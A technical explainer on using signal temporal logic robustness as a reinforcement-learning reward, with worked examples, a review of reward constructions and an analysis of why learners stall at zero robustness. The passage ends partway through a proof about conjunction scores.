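# Signal temporal logic robustness as a reinforcement-learning reward, and why learners get stuck at zero robustness

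## What is signal temporal logic, and what does robustness measure?

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. An engineer can use it to write "reach the goal within 5 seconds and always stay clear of the wall" as a formula, and a program can check a record of what a robot, a car or a circuit did against that formula. The program can return yes or no, or it can return a number called the robustness. This number is positive when the record meets the requirement and negative when it does not, and its magnitude grows with the margin.

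Robustness has attracted researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control a system by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Good rewards are hard to write. Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, warn that a poor one can lead the learner to fail at its goal, or to act unsafely while it collects a high score. Robustness seems to avoid this difficulty. Li and Belta (2016), in *A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Method for Persistent Time-Sensitive Tasks*, write that the user can specify the task in the logic with "no need to struggle with designing a good reward structure". In practice, a learner rewarded for robustness can settle on behaviour that scores zero, or barely more, when better behaviour exists. This happens partly because of how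 robustness is calculated.

### Signals, predicates and operators

A signal assigns a value, such as the voltage in a wire or the position and speed of a robot, to each moment in time. When a computer simulates or records the system, the signal becomes a list of samples, which roboticists usually call a trajectory.

The simplest STL formula is a predicate, a condition of the form h(x) ≥ 0, where x is the system's state at one moment and h is a function that turns the state into a real number. "The position is at least 4" becomes x − 4 ≥ 0, and "the position is at most 5" becomes 5 − x ≥ 0. For a round obstacle, h could be the robot's distance from the centre minus the obstacle's radius.

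Predicates combine through "not", "and" and "or", as in ordinary logic, and "if p then q" is shorthand for "not p, or q". Three further operators bring in time. Each has a window [a, b], which counts from the moment at which one evaluates the formula:

- "Always[a,b] φ" requires φ at every moment of the window.
- "Eventually[a,b] φ" requires φ at one moment of the window at least.
- "φ until[a,b] ψ" requires ψ at some moment of the window, and φ at all times before that moment.

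Many papers write G or □ for "always", F or ◇ for "eventually" and U for "until". The first two can be defined using "until", since "eventually φ" means the same as "true until φ", and "always φ" means that "eventually not φ" is false. Definitions differ on whether φ must hold at the two end points of an "until", but this rarely matters in practice.

Operators nest, and most of the logic's usefulness comes from that. Its inventors developed it in 2004 for checking simulated circuits, and their later overview, Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, has a typical requirement. The size of a signal x must always stay below 6. Whenever a trigger rises, it must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. As a formula:

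always ( |x| < 6 and ( trigger rises → eventually[0,600] always[0,300] |x| < 1 ) )

The inner window starts at the time when the "eventually" is satisfied, so a checker may need 900 time units of signal after a trigger to determine whether the formula holds.

### From a verdict to a number

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close a signal came to the opposite verdict. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, plot two signals that both obey the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One of them barely obeys it, and a little bounded noise is enough to make it fail. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, call such a case marginal satisfaction. They note that it matters a great deal for physical systems, where noise, numerical error and guessed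 parameters are normal.

Their remedy keeps the structure of the logic and changes what happens at the bottom. A predicate returns the value of h instead of true or false, and each operator then has a numerical counterpart. Write ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time t:

| Formula | Holds at time t when | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h is nonnegative at t | the value of h at t |
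| not φ | φ fails at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | both hold at t | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | at least one holds at t | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always[a,b] φ | φ holds throughout t+a to t+b | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over that window |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ holds somewhere in t+a to t+b | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over that window |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some t′ in the window, and φ holds from t up to t′ | the maximum, over t′ in the window, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest value of ρ(φ, ·) from t up to t′ |

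The robustness of a trajectory is the value of the whole formula at time 0. In continuous time, infimum and supremum replace minimum and maximum.

Minimum, maximum and negation each return one of their inputs, with negation reversing its sign. So however long the formula and the trajectory are, the robustness is the value of a single predicate at a single sample, possibly with its sign reversed.

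### A worked example

For example, a robot moves along a line, and its position x is 0, 2, 4.5 and 4 at times 0, 1, 2 and 3. The requirement is "eventually x is at least 4, and always x is at most 5", where "eventually" and "always" both cover all four times.

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position x | 0 | 2 | 4.5 | 4 |
| x − 4 | −4 | −2 | **0.5** | 0 |
| 5 − x | 5 | 3 | **0.5** | 1 |

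"Eventually" takes the maximum of the row for x − 4, which is 0.5. "Always" takes the minimum of the row for 5 − x, which is also 0.5. "And" takes the minimum of these two values, so the robustness is 0.5.

Both halves get their value from the sample at time 2. If that position rises to 4.6, the "always" half falls to 0.4, and if it drops to 4.4, the "eventually" half falls to 0.4. The total falls to 0.4 in either case. No trajectory can score above 0.5 on this formula, because satisfying it requires a sample between 4 and 5, and even the midpoint, 4.5, is only 0.5 from each limit.

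The other three samples do not affect the score as long as they stay at or below 4.5. The robot could start at −100 or finish at 1, and the score would still be 0.5. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, regard this dependence on only the most critical point as the main shortcoming of the standard definition. They propose a score that uses averages instead. Other researchers keep the worst case but use smooth robustness, which replaces the minimum and maximum with differentiable functions.

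### In what sense the number is a distance

Fainekos and Pappas start with a geometric definition. They measure the distance between two signals as the largest difference at any moment, so the signals within r of a given one fill a tube of radius r around it. The robustness degree of a signal is the radius of the widest tube around it in which every signal gets the same verdict, with a minus sign if the signal violates the formula. Its absolute value is the true distance to a change of verdict. Computing it directly would require the set of all signals that satisfy the formula, which in general nobody can write down.

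Computing the recursive value requires only the one signal. Fainekos and Pappas proved that its magnitude never exceeds the true distance given by the robustness degree. A score of 0.5 therefore guarantees that any signal that stays within 0.5 of this one at every moment also satisfies the formula. In the worked example the guarantee is tight, because raising the sample at time 2 by slightly more than 0.5 breaks the upper limit.

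Robustness can be smaller than the true distance to violation. Suppose a signal stays at 0 and must, at every moment, lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The two ranges together cover −2 to 2, so the true distance to violation is 2. The recursion scores each range separately, gets 1 for both, and returns 1. A more extreme example from the same paper is "always (x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0)". No signal can violate that formula, yet a signal at 0 scores 0. The gap arises because the recursion takes a maximum for "or" and "eventually", so formulas containing them can score lower than the true margin. For trajectories that satisfy their formula, the value is exact if the formula contains only "and" and "always", with any "not" applied directly to predicates. A robustness near zero therefore suggests that the margin is thin but does not prove it.

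All this assumes that each predicate's value is a distance, as x − 4 is. The general definition allows any function h, so Donzé and Maler's guarantee is weaker. If the robustness is r, the verdict stays the same as long as every predicate's value changes by less than r at every moment. How far the robot can stray without changing the verdict depends on how steeply h changes with the robot's state.

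Robustness computed from a signal's values doesn't measure how much delay the signal can tolerate. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that satisfy "eventually x is positive" with equal robustness. One is positive for much of the window, one has a brief spike, and one becomes positive just before the deadline. A slight delay would make the last one fail. The same is true of the worked example if its window ends at time 2. The positions 0, 2 and 4.5 still score 0.5, but a robot that starts one step late has reached only 2 by the deadline and scores −2. Donzé and Maler define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. Work on learning from STL mostly uses the version based on values, and "robustness" without qualification means that version.

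### A score of exactly zero

If the robot instead moves through positions 0, 2, 3 and 4, it reaches exactly 4 at the last sample, and its robustness is 0. Sources disagree on whether this meets the requirement.

Read literally, a requirement of at least 4 is satisfied by a value of exactly 4, where robustness is zero. Donzé and Maler count a predicate value of zero as true, and Kapoor and colleagues call a formula satisfied whenever its robustness is at least zero. In *TGPO*, a recent method for training robots on STL tasks, Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) go further, stating that robustness is nonnegative if and only if the trajectory satisfies the formula.

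A score of zero cannot always mean that a formula is satisfied, because if φ scores zero then "not φ" also scores zero, and they cannot both be true. According to Fainekos and Pappas, a positive value means the formula is satisfied, a negative value means it is violated, and zero is inconclusive, because a point on the edge of a region is at distance zero whether or not the region includes its edge. In an example from Li and Belta's paper, a robot must stay in a square defined by strict inequalities, including x > 10. At the point (10, 7) the score is 0, although x > 10 is false there.

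Mehdipour and colleagues describe a score of zero as inconclusive in the text, but their algorithms for computing the score count it as a failure. The convention matters when comparing experiments, because a policy that always stops exactly at 4 would have a success rate of 100% if zero counts as success and 0% if it counts as failure. A policy that always stops at 4.01 would succeed under both conventions, though its margin is barely larger.

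### Metres against radians

A robustness value has the units of the predicate that produced it. When a formula mixes units, the minimum compares numbers that have no common scale. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* that the result then has no direct physical meaning. They extend robustness to a more expressive logic than STL and note that their definition inherits this problem from the standard one.

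Kapoor and colleagues' cart-pole task shows how the choice of units can affect robustness. The formula requires that the cart always stay within 0.1 of the centre of its track and that the pole it balances always stay within 12° of vertical. With the cart centred and the pole upright, the position predicate scores 0.1 and the angle predicate scores 12 in degrees, or about 0.21 in radians. The robustness cannot exceed 0.1 in either case. If the pole tilts while the cart stays centred, the tilt starts to lower the robustness at about 6° when the angle is measured in radians, but only at 11.9°, just short of the limit, when it is measured in degrees.

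The choice of scale can also change which trajectory is best. Suppose the robot on the line measures its goal in decimetres and its upper limit in metres. The goal predicate becomes 10x − 40 ≥ 0, which is true at the same positions as before, but the peak that maximises robustness shifts from 4.5 to about 4.09 metres. A robot with the best possible score then clears its goal by only 9 centimetres.

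Chalupa and colleagues suggest dividing signals and thresholds by known operating bounds, so that every predicate is dimensionless. Mehdipour and colleagues likewise scale all signals to lie between −1 and 1. Robustness then no longer depends on the choice of units, but somebody still has to choose the bounds, which determine how much pole tilt counts the same as a given cart displacement.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

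The cart and pole also illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. At each time step the system is in a state, here the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The learner chooses an action, which is a push to the left or right. The system then moves to a new state, and the learner receives a reward. In the usual version of this task, the reward is 1 for every step on which the pole stays up.

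A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of this loop. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. The learner usually does not know the transition rule and must learn about it by acting.

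A policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The learner aims to find a policy with the highest expected return.

Algorithms pursue that aim in different ways. Li and Belta use Q-learning, which estimates the expected return of each action in each state and then picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the numbers that define the policy, typically the weights of a neural network. They run the policy many times to estimate how a small change in each weight would alter the expected return, then change all the weights slightly to increase it. Proximal policy optimization, which Meng and colleagues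 use, is a policy-gradient method. Because it improves the policy in small steps, it depends on the reward changing when behaviour changes slightly.

An STL formula does not fit directly into a Markov decision process (MDP). For example, a robot told to visit A and then B must know whether it has already visited A, which it cannot tell from its current position.

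## How does robustness become a reward for reinforcement learning?

For many STL tasks, the right action depends on what has already happened, as with the robot that must visit A and then B. Ikemoto and Ushio (2022) give another example in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*. A robot on a line must visit two regions, one from −2.5 to 0 and one from 0 to 2.5, at least once each in any four consecutive samples. Suppose its last four positions were −0.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Only the oldest is in the negative region, so the robot must return there on the next step. If the last four were −1.5, −2.5, −0.5 and 1.5, it could stay at 1.5 for now.

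The right action also depends on how much time is left. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot at position 2 that must get past 3 before a deadline. With one step left, it has to move towards 3, but at the start of the episode it could move the other way first and still meet the deadline.

Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise a sum of per-step rewards, while robustness is a single number for a whole trajectory. It comes from minimums and maximums, so it does not split into a sum, and it cannot be computed until the trajectory covers the formula's time windows. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, warn that this dependence on history can destabilise learning or even make it diverge, particularly in algorithms that estimate the value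 of each state, such as Q-learning.

### Paying once, at the end

The simplest robustness reward is zero at every step except the last, when the learner receives the robustness of the whole trajectory. This works for any formula and adds nothing to the state. However, the learner must then work out from one number which of several hundred actions were good, and the reward doesn't help when the policy needs information about its past actions that the current state doesn't contain.

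Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, tested this reward in some of the earliest experiments with continuous states and actions. They wrote their tasks in truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), which is related to STL and also computes robustness with minimums and maximums, but does not require time windows. They give the example of a robot that must put a beer in the fridge. In STL, the designer would have to specify how long each action may take, and a bad guess could make the task impossible for the robot's hardware.

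Their learning algorithm, relative entropy policy search, needs only one score per trajectory. It runs a batch of trajectories with some random variation, weights each one in proportion to exp(R/η), where R is the robustness, and moves the policy's parameters to the weighted average. The value of η is set by a limit on how far one update may shift the distribution of trajectories. Because the policy has separate parameters for every time step, it can steer toward one goal early in the episode and another later without a record of which goals it has reached.

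Li and colleagues first simulated a three-jointed arm moving in a plane, with noise on its joint velocities. In one task, the tip of the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In a harder task, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order, without returning to any of them, while avoiding three obstacles. They compared robustness with two hand-written rewards. One gave fixed amounts for events, such as 5 for reaching the goal and −2 for entering an obstacle. The other was a weighted sum of distances, with weights chosen by a grid search. Each comparison used four random seeds, with 200 rounds of updates on the easier task and 500 on the harder one.

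On the easier task, the tuned distance reward did about as well as robustness. On the harder task, robustness did much better than the other rewards, and the reward for events did not produce a useful policy. But Li and colleagues scored every policy by its robustness, which favours the learner trained on it. They argue that the hand-written rewards are too ambiguous to use for evaluation.

They then trained a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula required the arm never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot eventually, to keep the gripper closed until then, and to keep it open afterwards. The state had 21 dimensions and the action had 8. Training took 80 updates of 10 trajectories each, at about 6 seconds per trajectory, or roughly 80 minutes of motion. The researchers removed the toaster during training and let the arm pass through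 the space it had occupied, with a penalty that grew with depth. The resulting policy succeeded in all 10 trials, while a policy trained on a hand-tuned distance reward never learned when to open the gripper. Ten trials of one policy show that the method can work on a real robot, but they don't measure how often training would succeed.

Li and colleagues regard the minimum in the robustness formula as an advantage because it focuses learning on whichever subtask is currently worst. But they warn that when the predicates have different scales, the learner may learn only one subtask, so they rescaled the gripper predicates by hand to match the position predicates.

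### Keeping a window of past states

A year earlier, Jones, Aksaray and colleagues had added the missing history to the state in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Their method covers formulas that consist of one outer "always" or "eventually" around an inner formula φ. The patrol task "always, visit A within 2 steps and visit B within 2 steps" has this form.

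Deciding whether φ holds at a given moment takes only a limited number of samples. The horizon of φ is how many time steps ahead one has to look. For nested temporal operators, the upper ends of the windows add up. For "and" and "or", the horizon is the longer of the two parts' horizons. The inner part of the patrol task has a horizon of 2, so checking it takes three samples. Jones and colleagues write τ for this number of samples and treat the last τ states as a single state, which gives a model called a τ-MDP. After every step, the learner can compute the robustness of φ over the latest window from its current state alone.

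This gives one number per step, x₁ to xₙ. The robustness of the full formula is the largest of them for an outer "eventually" and the smallest for an outer "always". Q-learning still needs a sum. The 2015 paper changes the algorithm: it waits for the episode to end and works backwards, and for "eventually" it sets the value of each window to the larger of its own robustness and the discounted value of what follows. The 2016 paper by Aksaray and colleagues keeps ordinary Q-learning and changes the objective instead, with the log-sum-exp approximation:

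max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) log(exp(βx₁) + … + exp(βxₙ))

The right-hand side is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most (log n)/β, so a large enough β makes the approximation as close as needed. The logarithm is increasing and 1/β is a constant, so Aksaray and colleagues drop both, leaving a sum. The reward at each step is then exp(βx) for an outer "eventually". For an outer "always", the same steps applied to the minimum give −exp(−βx).

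Aksaray and colleagues' patrol experiment used β = 50 and 13 windows per episode, so the approximation is off by at most 0.05. The rewards are very uneven. Under "always", a window with robustness −0.5 receives a penalty of about 72 billion, a window at 0 receives 1, and a window at 0.1 receives 0.007. Once every window has slightly positive robustness, the learner has almost nothing to gain from a larger margin. A smaller β would spread the rewards more evenly but approximate the minimum less well. Aksaray and colleagues also note that a larger β slows Q-learning.

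The main drawback of the τ-MDP is its size. If the original system has m states, the new one can have up to m^τ. On a 4 × 4 grid with τ = 3, that is 4,096 states, though only 676 can occur because the robot moves at most one square at a time. The number soon becomes unmanageable with longer windows. When Meng and colleagues rebuilt the method in 2025 as a baseline for continuous tasks of up to 100 steps, they replaced Q-learning with proximal policy optimization. To handle general STL formulas, they put the entire trajectory into the state and gave the robustness as a reward at the end.

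### Replacing the window with flags

Most of the window is unnecessary. To know whether the robot has visited A recently enough, the learner needs only the time since its last visit. In *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020) therefore store one number, called a flag, for each temporal subformula inside the outer operator, and call the result an F-MDP.

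For "eventually", the flag jumps to 1 whenever the condition holds, then counts down to 0 in equal steps as the window runs out. For "always", it counts up from 0 to 1 while the condition holds and drops back to 0 as soon as it fails. (The update rule printed in the paper swaps the minimum and maximum, but Ikemoto and Ushio's later version is correct.) The number of states is now the original number multiplied by the number of values each flag can take, instead of the original number raised to a power that grows with τ.

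Venkataraman and colleagues compared the two models on a patrol task on a 6 × 6 grid, with 10,000 training episodes and three lengths of window. The entries are those in the table in which Q-learning stores its estimates, one for each state and action:

| Steps allowed between visits | Entries, F-MDP | Entries, τ-MDP | Training time, F-MDP | Training time, τ-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,916 | 17,000 | 6 minutes | 21 minutes |
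| 4 | 8,100 | 1 million | 18 minutes | 290 minutes |
| 5 | 11,664 | 8.1 million | 24 minutes | failed: table too large |

Flags cover fewer formulas. The method allows an outer "always" or "eventually" around "always" and "eventually" subformulas joined by "and" and "or", with no further temporal operators inside those. The flags also record when a condition last held but not by what margin, so the learner can no longer compute robustness from its state. Venkataraman and colleagues leave robustness to future work and reward only satisfaction, so a robot that clips the corner of region A gets the same reward as one that drives through the middle.

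Ikemoto and Ushio extended flags to neural networks and continuous states. In one of their tasks, a wheeled robot with a three-dimensional state has to revisit two regions, and checking whether it is on schedule takes 100 samples. The full window of samples would give the network 300 inputs, while the current state and two flags give it 5. In a comparison over ten random seeds, the learner with the full window failed to improve, while the learner with flags succeeded. The reduction in inputs is greatest when all the inner time windows end at the same moment. If they end at different times, the state generally has to include some raw past samples too.

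Another option is to use a recurrent neural network, which learns what to remember. It carries an internal state from one step to the next and updates it with each new observation. The engineer chooses the size of this state, which need not grow with the formula, and in principle no formula is excluded. But the network may not store the right facts, and it has to learn what to store from the same reward it is trying to maximise. Bozkurt and colleagues note that in methods that use a model of the system, gradients can vanish or explode when they pass back through long histories. Training a recurrent policy carries the same risk.

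Bozkurt and colleagues instead derive the memory from the formula, which they translate into a timed automaton. This machine moves between a finite set of locations according to the predicates and a clock. The learner's state then includes the automaton's active locations and their clock readings. The method works for all STL formulas, including deeply nested ones. The reward comes from the automaton's rule for accepting a trajectory, and any policy that earns the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. In their simulations, the learned policies had higher satisfaction rates and higher robustness than policies trained on robustness rewards.

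### A high average or a reliable success?

All of these methods need an objective, and maximising expected robustness can favour a different policy from maximising the probability of satisfaction. Suppose that policy A scores 0.1 in every run, while policy B scores 1 in 60% of runs and −0.5 in the rest. B's expected robustness is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, four times that of A. A learner that maximises expected robustness will therefore choose B and fail the task in 40% of runs, whereas one that maximises the probability of satisfaction will choose A, which never fails. Bozkurt and colleagues reject expected robustness as an objective for this reason. However, A's success depends on conditions staying as they were in training, because a disturbance only slightly larger than 0.1 might make every run fail.

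Jones and colleagues offer a proof that the two objectives agree for "eventually" formulas under certain assumptions, mainly that states closer to the satisfying region, or deeper inside it, tend to have higher robustness. But A and B can both exist under that assumption. A could be heading for a small goal region along a safe route, and B for a large one along an unreliable route. The proof raises the probability of success while holding fixed the average margins of successful and failed runs, but A and B differ in those margins. The result is therefore less general than the paper states.

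The experiments nevertheless favour robustness, because it is easier to learn from. In a patrol task with 1,200 training episodes, Jones and colleagues found that the policy trained on robustness always satisfied the formula and the policy trained on satisfaction never did. Aksaray and colleagues trained both kinds of policy for 2,000 episodes on their own patrol task. The robustness policy satisfied the formula in 93.6% of 500 runs, with an average robustness of 0.422. The satisfaction policy did so in 73.2%, with an average robustness of 0.084. On simpler tasks, where the robot only had to reach a region, both kinds of policy succeeded almost every time.

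Both papers explain the gap the same way. A trajectory that nearly completes the patrol has higher robustness than one that goes nowhere, so the learner gets partial credit and can improve step by step. A reward for satisfaction alone counts both as failures, so the learner searches at random until it happens to succeed. With unlimited training, a learner that maximised the probability of satisfaction would satisfy the formula at least as often as one that maximised robustness. The results therefore show which reward leads to faster learning on small grids, but give little evidence about which objective has the better optimum. Robustness also helps when no policy can satisfy the formula. Every policy then has zero probability of success, but maximising robustness still finds the one that comes closest.

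In a random environment, maximising the log-sum-exp reward doesn't maximise expected robustness. With β = 50 again, if the outer operator is "always", each of B's failures lowers the reward by at least 72 billion, while A loses less than 0.1 in a whole episode, so the learner chooses A. If the outer operator is "eventually", each of B's successes adds exp(50) and each of A's windows adds at most exp(5), so the learner chooses B. The reward favours extreme caution in the first case and gambling in the second, and the averages of 0.4 and 0.1 don't affect either choice.

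This also undermines a guarantee in the paper. Aksaray and colleagues state that the learned policy's expected robustness is within (log n)/β, or 0.05 in their patrol task, of the best possible. Under "always", choosing A over B would lose 0.3. They assume that the policy with the highest expected sum also has the highest expected logarithm of that sum. This is true when each policy always produces the same trajectory, but it can fail when trajectories are random.

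Bozkurt and colleagues propose a compromise that maximises the probability of satisfaction while assuming that a random disturbance acts on each predicate. A predicate that holds by a thin margin then has a probability of satisfaction below 1, so a larger margin raises the objective. The designer can tune how much the margin matters by changing the size of the assumed disturbance.

### The task as a constraint

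Often the task is not the only thing that matters. A robot may have to complete its patrol and also save fuel. Ikemoto and Ushio maximise a reward for low fuel use, J, subject to the requirement that a separate return for the STL task, J_STL, is at least some threshold l. They combine the two in one expression:

J + κ (J_STL − l)

In this technique, called Lagrangian relaxation, the policy maximises this while the multiplier κ, which is never negative, adjusts automatically. κ rises when the policy falls short of the threshold, giving the task more weight, and falls when the policy exceeds it. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2021) also treats the formula as a constraint on a cost. It uses tables rather than neural networks, with flags for the inner subformulas and one more for the outer operator.

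Ikemoto and Ushio found that the order of training matters. In one simulation, the robot had to reach one of two regions and stay there for 49 steps. When it trained on fuel use and the task together from the start, it used little fuel, but its task return stayed far below the threshold. When it trained on the task alone for the first 300,000 of 600,000 training steps, its task return came close to the threshold, and it could then reduce its fuel use.

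Their constraint indirectly measures whether the formula is satisfied, not by how much. In the task of revisiting two regions, each step contributes about −1 if the latest window violates the inner formula and almost 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of −40, a robot that violates the inner formula only during the first 50 steps just meets the constraint. But a violation at step 500 lowers the discounted total by only 0.007, although it breaks an "always" formula just as an early one does.

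### Allowing for delays

Reinforcement learning can also train a policy to tolerate delays. In *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) train for the time robustness that Donzé and Maler defined. They try two objectives: the probability that the trajectory tolerates a delay of δ steps, and the expected value of the worst ordinary robustness over all delays up to δ. Both use the τ-MDP with log-sum-exp rewards and need δ extra samples in the window, which enlarges an already large state.

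About 95% of runs tolerated the delay under either objective when the task was to reach a region and stay there, with δ = 2. The figures were 55% and 57% on a patrol task with δ = 1, where about 65% of runs satisfied the formula at all. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two objectives, which they attribute partly to the large β, because it makes the two rewards nearly the same in practice. They did not train a policy without the delay requirement, so the experiment does not measure how much tolerance the new objectives added. The patrol policies also had little spatial margin, with an average robustness of 0.04 under one objective and 0.08 under the other.

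## Why can learning stop at zero robustness?

A learner can end at or near zero robustness for four reasons:

- Zero is a local maximum. No small change to the policy raises the score, although a very different policy would do better.
- Zero is a plateau. Many policies score exactly zero, so the reward gives the learner no direction.
- The objective stops paying for robustness once it reaches zero.
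- The gradient reaches only a few critical samples, so most of the trajectory gets no guidance.

Several of these can apply at once, as a small example shows.

### A robot with two routes

A robot on a line starts at x = 0 and can move anywhere between −7 and 5. It must always keep x ≤ 4, and it must eventually reach either x ≥ 4 or x ≤ −6. It has time to visit both ends.

Only the highest and lowest positions on the robot's trajectory affect its score. Call them H and L. "Always" takes the minimum of 4 − x over time, which is 4 − H. "Eventually" takes the maximum over time of the larger of x − 4 and −6 − x, which is the larger of H − 4 and −6 − L. "And" takes the smaller of these two results:

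robustness = min( 4 − H, max( H − 4, −6 − L ) )

| Trajectory | H | L | Limit: 4 − H | Right goal: H − 4 | Left goal: −6 − L | Larger of the two goals | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 | −6 | −4 | −4 |
| Right to 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −6 | −2 | −2 |
| Right to 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Right to 5 | 5 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −6 | 1 | −1 |
| Left to −2 | 0 | −2 | 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
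| Left to −4 | 0 | −4 | 4 | −4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Left to −6 | 0 | −6 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left to −7 | 0 | −7 | 4 | −4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right to 4, then left to −7 | 4 | −7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right to 3, then left to −7 | 3 | −7 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the robot moves right, the score rises by one per unit until it peaks at 0 when the robot reaches 4. Beyond 4, the robot breaks the limit and the score falls. As the robot moves left, the score stays at −4 until the robot passes −2. The left-goal value rises from −6 to −4 over those two units, but the maximum is still the right-goal value, which is already −4. After that, the score climbs to 0 at −6 and to 1, the highest possible score, at −7.

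### Zero as a local maximum

A learner that improves its policy in small steps will go right, because at the start only steps to the right raise the score. It will then stop at 4, where the score is 0. Turning back at 3.9 misses the right goal by 0.1, and going on to 4.1 exceeds the limit by 0.1, so either change lowers the score to −0.1. To score above zero, the robot has to stay below 4 and also travel past −6. Making only one of these changes doesn't help. Turning back at 3 scores −1 and adding a trip to −7 scores 0, while doing both scores 1.

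Getting stuck is a general difficulty when optimizing robustness. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, point out that the minimums and maximums in robustness make it non-convex for most interesting formulas, so gradient-based methods may find only a local maximum. Smooth approximations give these methods a gradient everywhere, but the problem remains non-convex.

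The best score on the right-hand route is exactly zero because its goal begins right at the limit. If the goal began at 3.8, the robot could turn back at 3.9 with a margin of 0.1 on each side, and the learner would stop there with a barely positive score. If the goal began at 4.2, the best score on the right would be −0.1. The learner stops near zero because the route it has found leaves little room between two requirements, not because of anything special about zero.

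Whether the learner gets stuck also depends on how widely it explores. At the start, a random trial that goes left to −5 scores −1, which is much better than −4 and could lead the learner to take the left-hand route. Once the policy has settled at 4, a trial scores higher only if it stays short of 4 and also goes past −6.

### Shadowing and plateaus

When the robot adds a trip to −7 to its right-hand route, the "eventually" half of the formula rises from 0 to 1, but the "always" half stays at 0, so the minimum does too. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. Raising the robustness of one requirement in a conjunction doesn't raise the total unless that requirement was the only one at the minimum. If five requirements all score −1, a learner can improve four of them and receive the same reward.

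Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) call the same effect masking in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*. Their trees combine STL formulas into larger tasks, and one kind of node requires a set number of its subtasks to succeed, say three out of five. The node's score is then the third-highest of the five subtask scores, so a small improvement to any of the other four doesn't change the node's score.

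In the robot's case, shadowing creates a plateau. Every trajectory that peaks at exactly 4 scores 0, whether the robot then stays where it is or travels all the way to −7. If the robot's trips left happened to grow until they passed −6, it could then gain by turning back a little before 4, since a peak of 3.9 with a trip to −7 scores 0.1. But the reward is the same for every trip that stops short of −6, so the learner would have to cover that distance by chance, and until then any variation in the peak would lower its reward.

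The flat stretch at the start of the left-hand route has a different cause. The robustness of an "or" is the maximum over its options, so progress on a lower-scoring option doesn't raise it until that option becomes the best. "Shadowing" strictly refers to "and", but either operator can leave a learner with no signal about how to improve.

A plateau can also form partway through an episode. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner reward each step with the change in the robustness of the trajectory so far, and they note that no later action can repair a safety violation. In the example, a robot that has touched 5 cannot score above −1 in that episode. A robot that has touched 4 cannot score above 0, so it gets no reward for later going to −7 under this scheme either.

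Sometimes zero is the highest possible score. If the robot starts at the limit of 4, and the "always" requirement covers that first sample, no policy can score above 0. A policy that stays at the limit then gets the same score as one that moves well inside it.

### Why a different score for "and" cannot help at exactly zero

Varnai and Dimarogonas asked what a better score for "and" could look like. Write A(ρ₁, ρ₂) for the score of two requirements whose robustness values are ρ₁ and ρ₂. They proved that A cannot have all of these properties:

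- Soundness: A is nonnegative when ρ₁ and ρ₂ are both nonnegative, and negative otherwise.
- Idempotence: A(ρ, ρ) = ρ, so stating a requirement twice doesn't change its score.
- Smoothness: A is continuous, and so are its slopes.

The proof considers what happens when one requirement is exactly at zero.

1. Hold ρ₂ at some positive value and let ρ₁ rise to zero from below. Soundness makes A negative until ρ₁ reaches zero, and nonnegative once it does. A continuous function cannot jump, so A(0, ρ₂) = 0.
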